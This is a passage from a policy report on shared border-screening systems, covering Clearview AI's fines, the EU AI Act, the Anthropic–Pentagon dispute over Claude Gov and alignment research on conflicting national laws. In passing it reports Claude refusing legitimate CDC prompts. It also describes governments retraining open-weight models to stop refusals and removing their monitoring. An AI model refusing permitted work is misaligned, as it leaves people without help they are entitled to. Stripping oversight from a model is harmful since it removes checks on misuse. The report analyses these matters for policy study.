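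Before that could happen, Clearview got permission to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal. The hearing ran from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*), and no judgment had been reported by early December. Privacy International, an intervener in the case, argues that serving foreign police does not exempt a company. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

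Clearview has a point that finding one matching photograph is not monitoring in the everyday sense, but the links that come with a match can show where someone has been and with whom, and a police force can repeat the search as often as it likes. The company's warning about its business is harder to judge. If Clearview can't tell which faces belong to UK residents, it might have to delete far more images than the order covers to be sure of complying, and police in other countries would lose those images too.

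Because Clearview's collection is not configured separately for each country, either outcome of the case creates a difficulty. If Clearview wins, British law will give people in Britain little protection from searches that foreign police make through a private company. If it loses, one country's regulator could reduce what every other customer can find.

### Fines that Clearview has not paid

EU regulators have reached firmer decisions than Britain's but have had little success in enforcing them. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million. Clearview did not contest the Dutch fine in time, so it cannot appeal. It said that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

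That is wrong under EU law, because the data protection rules can apply to a foreign company that monitors people in the EU, but it may well be right in practice. A regulator can't seize assets outside its territory, and American courts have traditionally declined to collect fines for foreign governments. The Dutch regulator therefore said it would look into whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers.

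Regulators have found it easier to act against Clearview's users than against Clearview itself. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation, and ordered staff training. The authority had jurisdiction over the police, who had to respond. When a country's agencies use a foreign system, controlling the agencies may therefore work better than pursuing the supplier.

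### What the EU AI Act requires of border systems

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts duties on both suppliers and users. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet. Clearview builds its database this way, but the Act mainly covers systems sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. A company that scrapes European faces in the United States and sells searches only to American police may fall outside the Act. Data protection law reaches further here because whether it applies can depend on where the people in the photographs are.

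Border and migration systems appear on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which it permits under conditions. The list includes systems that:

- serve as lie detectors or similar tools;
- assess the security, irregular migration or health risk of someone who enters or wants to enter the EU;
- help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits;
- detect or identify people at the border, apart from checks of travel documents.

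The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The supplier must also assess the system against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The agency that uses the system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assess its effect on fundamental rights. Both must register border systems in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see.

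For face searches, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for border control and policing if they consider it disproportionate, so two member states using the same software may have different checks.

Much of today's border screening may fall outside these duties. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and under the preamble this definition should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Name matching and handwritten rules, which goTravel uses and ETIAS will use, could therefore be excluded even when they lead to the same interrogation at the airport as an AI system would.

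The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. The latest deadline, 31 December 2030, is for the systems that affect the most travellers, the AI components of the EU's large databases (such as the Schengen Information System, the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS), if they were already in service by the Act's cut-off date.

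Article 2(4) of the EU AI Act exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements on law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU or its members. To qualify, they must provide adequate safeguards for people's fundamental rights. If an American agency used a learned model to score a traveller and sent the score to Dutch police, the Act would ordinarily apply because the police would be using the output in the EU. If the exemption held, the agency would have no obligations under the Act, but the Act's preamble says that the Dutch police would remain responsible for using the score lawfully.

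It is doubtful whether the exemption would cover the planned EU–US framework agreement on border screening, because Article 2(4) mentions only law enforcement and judicial cooperation. The article also does not mention companies, so a supplier to the American agency would have to argue, much as Clearview has, that its customer's exemption extends to it.

General-purpose models are a further difficulty because they have no single intended use. Under Article 25, an agency that uses a model to assess travellers' risk, when the model was not sold for border screening, can legally become its provider and take on the supplier's duties. This gives the agency a reason to be careful about repurposing a model. But a small border agency can't easily document the training data of a model built by an American company without that company's help. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively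 for military, defence or national security purposes, the field in which Anthropic and the Pentagon had their dispute.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, models for national security customers. Anthropic permitted the department some uses that it forbids to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin listed these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

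In the autumn of 2025 the department asked for a new contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the company to accept by 27 February. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet national needs. Judge Lin noted that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

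Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with it. The Department of Homeland Security moved to block its staff from Anthropic's tools, although the dispute was about the military. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next morning one of his under secretaries emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a draft contract, saying they were "very close".

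The government had used two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. It won the California case on 27 August, when Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. She accepted that the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

In the second case, the federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it ruled 2 to 1 for the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion, the majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a national security risk covered by the statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights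 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Lin had found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes it to the rejected contract terms instead.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which quotes the filing. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,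 Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. In mid-November the case was still open and the designation remained in force.

### Who may limit a government's use

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the law decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. The department also feared interference, and its under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He later said that in a December 2025 meeting the company's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a prohibition. If they did propose this, a commander had good reason to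 object, since a military operation can't wait for a company to respond.

The fear of sabotage has less support in the California record. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. The company had shown, without contradiction, that once the department was using a model, it could not access, alter or shut down that model or see what officials typed.

Anthropic made two arguments for its limits. First, Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the company knew its models' failure modes. A manufacturer can reasonably say this about its product, though a military customer could answer that it tests the models itself. Second, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" is too weak a limit. The company was asking for more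 protection than Congress had enacted, and it is fair to question whether it had the authority to do so.

Anthropic's best reply is that it was not forcing anyone to buy. At the May hearing, its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that a government that distrusts a model can decline to do business with the company (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The two courts reached different results, but neither held that a supplier may impose limits on a government that rejects them. They disagreed over what the government may do, besides declining to buy, to a supplier that refuses to remove its limits.

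If other governments adopted the phrase "all lawful uses", a border agency with that phrase in its contract could use the model for anything its country's legislature permits. Governments with broad terrorism laws could use the same model to search for protesters, and a supplier that had accepted the phrase everywhere would have no minimum standard common to all its contracts.

Anthropic's own limit also gives foreigners little protection. Its contract with the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, so a Kenyan or Dutch traveller whose messages an American agency analysed in bulk would have to rely on some other rule. The wording suits a contract between an American company and its own government, but it shows how easily a supplier's ethical limit can follow the law of its home state.

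### What a national or government version may change

Developers publish some rules about which limits can change for a government customer. Anthropic's policy on exceptions, first published in 2024, lets the company adjust its usage restrictions for selected government agencies according to their mission and legal authority. The original version gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example and kept the bans on designing or using weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon users permitted offensive cyber operations. Such a policy can therefore loosen as a customer becomes more important, and outsiders may learn of the change only through a lawsuit.

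Anthropic also publishes a constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and whose instructions it should give weight to. The constitution absolutely prohibits some actions, such as helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power. But it applies to the models available to the general public, and Anthropic says some specialised models do not fully fit it. A reader can't tell from the constitution which parts apply to Claude Gov.

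OpenAI's programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, began in May 2025. It offers help with local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to a country's language and culture. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, sets limits on this adaptation. It says the models should never be used to facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and that in OpenAI's own consumer products, localisation should not override the more important rules except for legal compliance.

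That exception covers the hardest cases. A government that wants ChatGPT to leave out its critics can pass a law requiring it, and the company must then decide whether to comply, refuse or leave the country. The Model Spec's ban on facilitating persecution ought to rule out the worst requests, but a national partner can't tell from it in advance which laws OpenAI would refuse to follow. The localisation commitment covers ChatGPT, but not every system a border agency might build with OpenAI's models.

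Anthropic and OpenAI both let national law shape what a government may do with their systems. Anthropic considers an agency's legal authority when it grants an exception, and OpenAI takes legal compliance into account when it adapts a product. Neither company publishes a list of the changes it has agreed with each government, so a visa applicant can't find out which version an official used.

### Contract, training and deployment software

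A supplier can put a limit in its contract, in the model's training or in the software around the model, and these give it very different amounts of control. Much of the argument over Claude came from treating them as the same thing. Judge Lin's ruling describes all three.

| Where the limit is | Who can alter it | How it worked on Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or usage policy | Supplier and customer, by agreement | Banned two uses, but Anthropic could not enforce the ban technically or see how officials used the model |
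| Training | The supplier, by training a new model; the customer decides whether to install it | Remained fixed in each deployed model, which the department and cloud companies tested first |
| Deployment software | Whoever controls the service the model runs on | Recorded a risk score for each prompt, but could not block anything or show Anthropic the scores |

The prohibitions that caused the dispute were in the contract. If an official had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower. The UN is in much the same position if a government breaks its promises about goTravel.

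A limit trained into a model is more robust because it applies wherever the model is used. It can also interfere with legitimate work, since the model usually can't verify who is asking or why. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A border agency that investigates trafficking could have the same problem with a model trained to avoid descriptions of sexual exploitation. Training is also a poor way to follow conflicting laws. One model could learn different rules for different countries, but it would have to rely on customers to say truthfully where they were and what their laws allowed.

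Deployment software can be more exact. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect some harmful activity as it happens and may intervene. OpenAI chose this method for the agreement it announced with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. It said its models would run in the cloud, it would keep control of its safety software, and employees with security clearance would stay involved. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". OpenAI keeps a means of intervening that Anthropic lacked on Claude Gov, but the software would have to detect mass surveillance from individual prompts, many of which would look like ordinary analysis.

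The Pentagon said it feared that a supplier might interfere with a model during an operation, yet a supplier that controls the deployment software could do that more easily than one with only a contract. A foreign government has still more reason to worry, because it would depend on a company that Washington can pressure with contracts, designations and the Defense Production Act, and it has no comparable leverage of its own.

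A government that wants to avoid this can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on its own computers. Its engineers can retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, and can leave out any monitoring software. The developer's licence may still prohibit some uses, but the developer won't be able to see them. Any effective limit would then have to come from that government's own law and courts, as it did when Sweden's regulator fined the police.

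## Whose rules a shared system can follow

Governments, courts and companies have handled conflicting laws in six ways in the systems described so far.

| Design | Example | Who sets the rules | What happens when laws conflict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state's rules exported | US terrorist watchlist | The listing state | The receiving state decides how to act, usually without the evidence | The receiving state can't see which standard it is applying |
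| Local configuration | goTravel, GTAS | Each government | Each government follows its own law | Nobody outside can stop an abusive rule |
| Central filter | Interpol notices | Members make requests and central staff reject some | Staff refuse requests that break the shared rules | Governments can disguise a case or use another channel |
| Common floor enforced by a court | EU law on PNR and ETIAS | The EU legislature, subject to the Court of Justice | EU law prevails | It needs a court that every state accepts, and states can be slow to comply |
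| Bargained agreement | EU–US framework | Negotiators | The text settles some conflicts and leaves the rest to each side | The stronger party gets more of its terms |
| Limits set by the supplier | Claude Gov | The company, through its contract and training | The company can refuse to sell | The company may not see a breach, and the customer can buy elsewhere |

Real systems mix these designs. ETIAS will apply common screening rules, for example, but member states will add their own watchlist entries.

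Governments need a common answer only when one decision binds several of them. Each government that uses goTravel runs its own copy, so it can follow its own law without consulting the others. But an ETIAS authorisation will cover travel to 30 countries, and agencies that share a learned model share its weights. In such cases, governments need a way to combine their laws. Voting theory, which studies how groups turn individual judgments into one decision, helps show which methods can work.

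### Choosing a threshold by majority vote

Suppose five governments share a program that gives each traveller a risk score from 0 to 100, and they must agree on the score at which it flags someone. They prefer thresholds of 50, 60, 65, 80 and 90. No other threshold can beat the median, 65, in a majority vote, because the three governments that prefer 50, 60 and 65 would vote against any higher one, and the three that prefer 65, 80 and 90 would vote against any lower one.

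The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median wins in this way whenever voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite point on the scale and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. The median is also harder to shift by exaggerating. The five thresholds average 69, and the government that wants 90 could raise that average to 71 by claiming to want 100, but the median would stay at 65.

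Preferences about thresholds are probably single-peaked in most cases, because a government that worries more about missed attacks will want a lower threshold. But a government's first choice might be a high threshold, so that it can interview everyone the program flags, and its second choice a low threshold, with only a bag search for those flagged. A medium threshold would be its last choice, because the program would flag too many people to interview.

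One such government can leave the vote without a clear winner. Suppose it ranks the options, from best to worst, high, low, medium, while a second government ranks them low, medium, high and a third ranks them medium, high, low. Low then beats medium, medium beats high, and high beats low, each by two votes to one. Because no option beats both of the others, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

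Changing the voting method does not fully solve this problem. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet four reasonable conditions unless one voter dictates the result. The conditions are that the method works for any set of rankings, produces a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only voters' preferences between those two.

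*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options and the winner depends on the counting method. A Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, selects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, selects A. A third method, which discards the narrowest majority in a cycle, selects B. Governments would therefore have to agree on a counting method before they knew which one favoured them.

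### Voting on the reasons for a listing

A threshold is one number, but the decision to list someone usually depends on several judgments. Suppose three states keep a joint watchlist, and a man belongs on it if the group he allegedly supports is terrorist and there is enough evidence linking him to it. State A accepts both points. State B agrees that the group is terrorist but finds the evidence too weak. State C thinks there is enough evidence but considers the group a lawful political movement.

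If the states vote on each point separately, A and B outvote C on the group, and A and C outvote B on the evidence. The system then flags the man, although B and C would each have cleared him. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that no procedure that gives all voters equal weight and decides every point by the same rule can guarantee a consistent set of answers.

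A simple calculation suggests the problem need not be rare. If each state were equally likely to accept or reject each point, independently of the other states and the other point, there would be 64 equally likely combinations of judgments. Voting point by point would flag the man in 16 of them, and in six of those, at least two of the three states would have cleared him. Real governments influence each other, so the true proportion could be very different.

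Governments can also create this problem without voting on individual people. One international committee might decide which groups count as terrorist while a separate agreement sets the standard of evidence. Software that applied both decisions could flag people whom most participating states would clear.

If the states voted only on whether to list the man, they would avoid this result, since B and C would vote to clear him. But they would then struggle to explain their decision to a court, because a majority accepts each part of the case against him. The states would do better to judge the whole case separately, each under its own law, and record each result on the watchlist. A border officer would then see that A had listed the man and that B and C had not.

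### Applying the strictest rule

Governments could avoid voting by always applying the law that protects the traveller most. If one state allows officials to keep booking data for five years and another requires them to delete it after six months, deleting everything after six months complies with both laws, because the first state permits longer storage but does not require it.

The method fails when one law requires what another forbids. Suppose the first state requires the shared system to keep all records for five years so that auditors can examine them. No retention period would then comply with both laws. In general, a shared system can comply with all the laws only if there is at least one action that every law allows.

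Airlines faced a conflict of this kind after 2001, when American law required them to hand over booking data and EU privacy law restricted the transfer. Following the stricter privacy law would have exposed them to American penalties. The United States and the EU negotiated an agreement in 2004 to deal with the conflict.

A government can sometimes avoid a conflict between laws by not acting. Suppose state A must tell a refused traveller the reason, but state B forbids A to reveal the intelligence behind B's watchlist entry. A can comply with both laws by not acting on the entry, unless another law obliges it to act, as the 1990 Schengen convention generally did.

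Governments also have to decide whether "strictest" means the most protective of travellers or the most cautious about security. ETIAS uses the second meaning, since a reasoned objection from one of the states consulted is enough to refuse an authorisation. Under such a rule, if ten states each wrongly objected to 1% of harmless applicants, independently of one another, together they would block almost 10%. ETIAS should wrongly block a smaller share because it consults only states that have supplied relevant data.

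### Why governments cannot outvote a prohibition

A vote treats each government's position as a preference. A government that wanted a threshold of 80 and gets 65 likes the system less, but may accept it in return for something else. But if a constitutional court has prohibited a certain kind of police search, a vote among governments does not make that search lawful. People searched that way can still sue, and their government usually has no power to bargain away their rights.

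A state can agree in advance to be bound by laws it votes against, as EU members have done by treaty for much EU legislation. This consent has limits. For example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reserves the power to stop German authorities from applying EU measures that violate the core of the German constitution.

Governments designing a shared system should remove any option that a participant's law forbids before they vote on the rest. If no option remains for a function, they can let each country run it separately, change one of the conflicting laws or leave the function out.

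### What local settings cannot change

Running a function separately in each country only partly resolves conflicts between national laws if the shared parts already contain one country's judgments. For example, a government can choose how closely a name must match an entry on a foreign watchlist, but it cannot choose the standard the other state used to list the person.

The same applies to a learned model. Suppose country A treats disruptive protest as terrorism, and developers train a model on its past arrests. The model gives a protester a score of 90 and an arms smuggler a score of 70. Country B, where the protest is legal, wants to flag only the smuggler. The model flags only the protester at a threshold of 80, both at 60, and neither at 95.

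No threshold gives country B the result it wants, because a threshold changes how many people the model flags but not the order in which it ranks them. Country B would need to retrain the model on cases its own officials have labelled, and a small country may not have enough of them.

Watchlist entries are easier to fix. The listing state could attach to each entry the alleged offence, the legal definition it applied and the standard of evidence. A receiving government could then set its software to ignore entries that its own law would not support. The listing state may have good reason to withhold the evidence itself, but these three details would rarely expose a source.

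### Steering a model towards one country's standards

Researchers in pluralistic alignment study how one AI model should behave when the people it serves disagree. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, described three possible aims that later researchers still use:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers.
- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies.
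- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Steerability is the most useful of these for border screening, because officials could tell a model to apply Dutch standards at a Dutch airport. A range of reasonable answers might help an analyst comparing laws, but an officer still has to decide whether to let the traveller through. A distributional model could be unfair because two identical travellers could get different treatment. If 60% of a population considered a group terrorist, the model would give that answer about six times in ten.

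Few researchers have tested steering language models by country. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works and found 29 that both stated a pluralistic aim and measured it against the views of real people. Only seven of those 29 tested steering by country or region.

Wu and Bodhwani also show how an overall score can hide serious errors. In their hypothetical example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall figure of 50%. A supplier that serves two countries therefore has to test its model separately for each.

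The best method for making models pluralistic is also unsettled. One approach, Modular Pluralism, combines a main model with smaller models that represent different communities. *VITAL* (2025) tested it on health questions, and ordinary prompting consistently covered more of the relevant values. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several perspectives without community models.

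Most of this research concerns people's opinions, which can differ from their country's law. For example, most residents might support a kind of police search that their constitutional court has banned. A model can also produce correct outputs without following the intended decision process. In one domain examined in *Whose Alignment?* (2026), models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well they followed that process. A model might reproduce most Dutch decisions while applying another country's reasoning, and officials might notice only when an unusual case arose.

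### How training combines preferences

Ordinary training already combines people's preferences, although developers do not usually call it a vote. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that score higher.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking tends to favour compromise answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

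Near-copies of an answer can change the result of a Borda count. Suppose three of five governments prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Someone then adds a slightly worse paraphrase of B, which all five rank directly below B. With two points for first place and one for second, B now wins by seven points to six, although no government has changed its mind about A and B. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this can easily affect training.

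Conflicting laws create a more basic problem, because a prohibition enters the count as just another low ranking. If one government's law forbids an answer that the other four like, that answer can still get the highest score. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. In this example, that would remove the fifth government's objection from the data.

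Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use voting theory to decide whom to consult and how to combine their views. Ideally, developers would consider the preferences of everyone the system affects. For border screening, that would include foreign travellers, whom a vote among governments leaves out.

### Choosing a law for the system to follow

Researchers in legal alignment want AI systems to comply with the law directly, instead of relying only on people's preferences. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat the law as a minimum standard to which developers can add ethical limits. They identify several places whose law might apply, including where the system operates and where its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects are located.

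These places can easily be in different countries. Suppose an American company built the software that checks the woman flying from Nairobi to Madrid, and the company runs it on servers in Ireland. The laws that could apply then include those of Spain, the United States, Ireland and Kenya.

Kolt and colleagues suggest using established conflict-of-laws principles, which courts apply when a case has links to several countries. Location data, contracts and current legal databases could help a system identify the right law. But they leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to choose it, and governments often disagree about that. Countries also have their own conflict-of-laws rules, so a Spanish judge and an American judge could choose different laws for the same traveller.

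Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, but they also warn that systems free to choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law. As one response, they consider aligning systems with international human rights where national law violates those rights.

The main reason given for trusting the law is that legitimate, publicly accountable institutions make it. This is a good reason to prefer legislation to a company's private policy in a working democracy, but a much weaker one when an unelected government has written a terrorism law to silence its critics.

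*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) draws on agency law, the common law rules for people who act on behalf of others. An agent can serve several "coprincipals" in the same matter, and a government can be a principal. Agents must follow lawful instructions and must sometimes ask for clarification. They must not use a principal's confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's.

Designers could apply the confidentiality rule to a shared screening system by preventing it from searching one government's records for another without permission. But the duties Kolt describes do not specify what an agent should do when its principals give contradictory orders, or whose law determines what is "lawful". An agent also owes loyalty only to its principals, which here are the participating governments. A system could therefore serve all of them loyally and still treat a traveller unjustly.

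### Experiments with different countries' laws

A model can follow local law only if it can tell one country's law from another's. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,149 questions about the laws of China, California and Germany, applying all three legal systems to the same facts. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent.

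| Task | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer under one named jurisdiction | 99.6% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Match each conclusion to its jurisdiction | 43.7% | 86.9% | 40.5% |

The scores for one named jurisdiction may be too high, because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three models agreed on the answer and the legal sources. The matching scores may exaggerate how much the models confuse legal systems. GPT-5.6 matched each jurisdiction correctly about half the time and all three 43.7% of the time, so it tended to get either everything right or almost everything wrong. This pattern may mean that it misunderstood the task.

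The models were much worse at citing the law. Even with one named jurisdiction, these three scored only 46 to 61 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing sources. An officer defending a refusal in court would need the correct source as well as the correct answer. The questions covered contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, so the results may not apply to border law.

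When a question doesn't specify a country, models often have to assume one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese and with three sets of instructions. One person classified the 2,520 replies, and a second agreed with 83% of the classifications in a sample of 150.

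When instructed to give a single answer, the models based 74.5% of replies to English prompts on American rules and 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts on Chinese rules. With no added instructions, they more often gave general answers or compared several countries. But in every condition, all seven models leaned towards the country associated with the prompt's language. A Kenyan officer who writes in English could therefore get an answer based on American law. Designers of a border system can reduce this risk by requiring the officer to enter the jurisdiction.

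A model's country of origin may also affect how well it follows a given country's rules. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) reports that Chinese models complied more than other models in every area of a 2,303-question test. The gap does not show whether a foreign model could follow the Chinese rules if an official told it to. Safety tests can have a national bias too. The legal standards in *SafeLawBench* (2025) come mainly from mainland China and Hong Kong, so a model that scores well may still give answers that would be unlawful elsewhere.

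A model that knows the law may still break it while carrying out a task. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski and Ibrahim (2025) give AI agents harmless requests that they could fulfil lawfully or unlawfully, compare their actions with EU law, and examine whether adding the relevant legislation to the instructions improves compliance. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) tests ten models on requests that are themselves illicit, in both Chinese and American legal settings. Governments could run similar tests with their own border laws before letting a model advise officers.

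### Universal rights and state sovereignty

A model could apply every country's law perfectly, and people would still have to decide which law it should apply. Universalists believe that some rights belong to everyone and that no government should be able to disable them in a shared system. Sovereigntists believe that each country should decide through its own institutions whom to admit and which risks to accept. They point out that voters can remove a government that sets a threshold badly, but cannot remove a foreign company or a UN official.

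The most serious objection to universalism is that governments can agree on the wording of a right but disagree about what it means. The main treaty on civil and political rights lets states restrict free expression when necessary for national security, and governments differ greatly over when that is. If a supplier built a universal limit on such restrictions into its software, every country would get that supplier's interpretation.

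Universalists can partly answer this by keeping the common floor narrow. International law bans torture and bans sending people to countries where they would face it, with no exception for national security. Most governments have accepted this ban by treaty, so a supplier that enforced it would not be imposing a foreign value on them. Universalists have a weaker case for a worldwide limit on how long officials may keep booking data, because governments have made no comparable commitment on that.

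The strongest objection to sovereigntism is that the people it harms often have no say in the law. Foreign travellers can't vote in the country that screens them, and a government may have imprisoned the opponents who would have changed its law. A government also does more than govern itself when it shares a watchlist entry or asks another country to make an arrest, as when Bahrain's red notice led to Hakeem al-Araibi's detention in Thailand.

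Sovereignty also limits what a state can expect of others. If each state may decide for itself, its officers should not have to act on another state's entry in a shared database without making their own assessment. Universalists can support the same rule because it protects the traveller. The EU Court of Justice applied a version of it in *Commission v Spain*, its 2006 ruling on unexplained German alerts.

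The two sides still disagree about a government that uses a shared system against its own critics at its own airports. Sovereigntists can object to the law but not to the government's right to apply it. Universalists would want the supplier to deny such a government the system, or to withdraw it once the abuse was discovered.

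## Who can audit a shared system and who answers for its errors

Whichever law a shared system ought to follow, someone has to be able to check that it does. An auditor who wants to know why border police detained a traveller, and whether it could happen again, needs five things:

- the watchlist entry and the evidence behind it;
- the screening rule or trained model, with the threshold in use;
- the data that the system received about the traveller;
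- the outcome of the hit, meaning what officers did and whether they had the right person;
- the power to demand a change.

An auditor who has only the watchlist entry can check whether the listing met its standard, but not whether the software keeps matching it to the wrong people. If the auditor has only the outcome, they can tell that somebody made a mistake but not who. The auditor also needs data on travellers the system did not flag to estimate how many real targets it misses.

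Different bodies usually hold these things. In the table, the row on the EU–US agreement follows the April 2026 draft.

| System | Entries and evidence | Rules or model | Input data | Outcomes of hits | Power to demand change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US watchlist | Threat Screening Center holds entries; nominating agencies hold evidence | US federal agencies | Whoever screens the traveller, including foreign governments | Whoever acts on the hit; the Center only if told | The Center, and US courts in some cases; GAO can only recommend |
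| Interpol | General Secretariat holds notices; the requesting country holds evidence | General Secretariat | Each country's border police | The country that makes the stop or arrest | Interpol's Commission, for Interpol's own files |
| goTravel | Each government | Each government; the UN maintains the code | Each government | Each government | That country's own oversight authority and courts |
| ETIAS | Member states, Europol and Interpol | Central Unit at Frontex | Central system built by eu-LISA | National units and border police | Data protection authorities and courts, including the EU Court of Justice |
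| EU–US agreement | The state whose database receives the query | US officials choose whom to query; each bilateral agreement defines risk | DHS and the state that answers | DHS | Each side's own bodies; either side can suspend the exchange |

With goTravel, one national authority could in principle examine everything, but that authority belongs to the state whose conduct it would be examining. ETIAS will be subject to the strongest outside control, because a court can order Frontex or a member state to change what it does.

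Auditors who get access may still be unable to publish what they find. GAO analysed six years of records on police encounters with people on the US watchlist, but its January 2026 report omitted the yearly number of confirmed matches because the FBI considered the figures sensitive. Another federal auditor, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, published a long review of the watchlist in January 2025 and counted about 6,000 Americans on it, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The board, which can only recommend changes to the watchlist, lost its quorum the same month. Its remaining member, Beth Williams, said its oversight had not ended, and Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* quotes her pointing out that staff had produced recommendations during an earlier period without a quorum.

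### Why errors stay invisible

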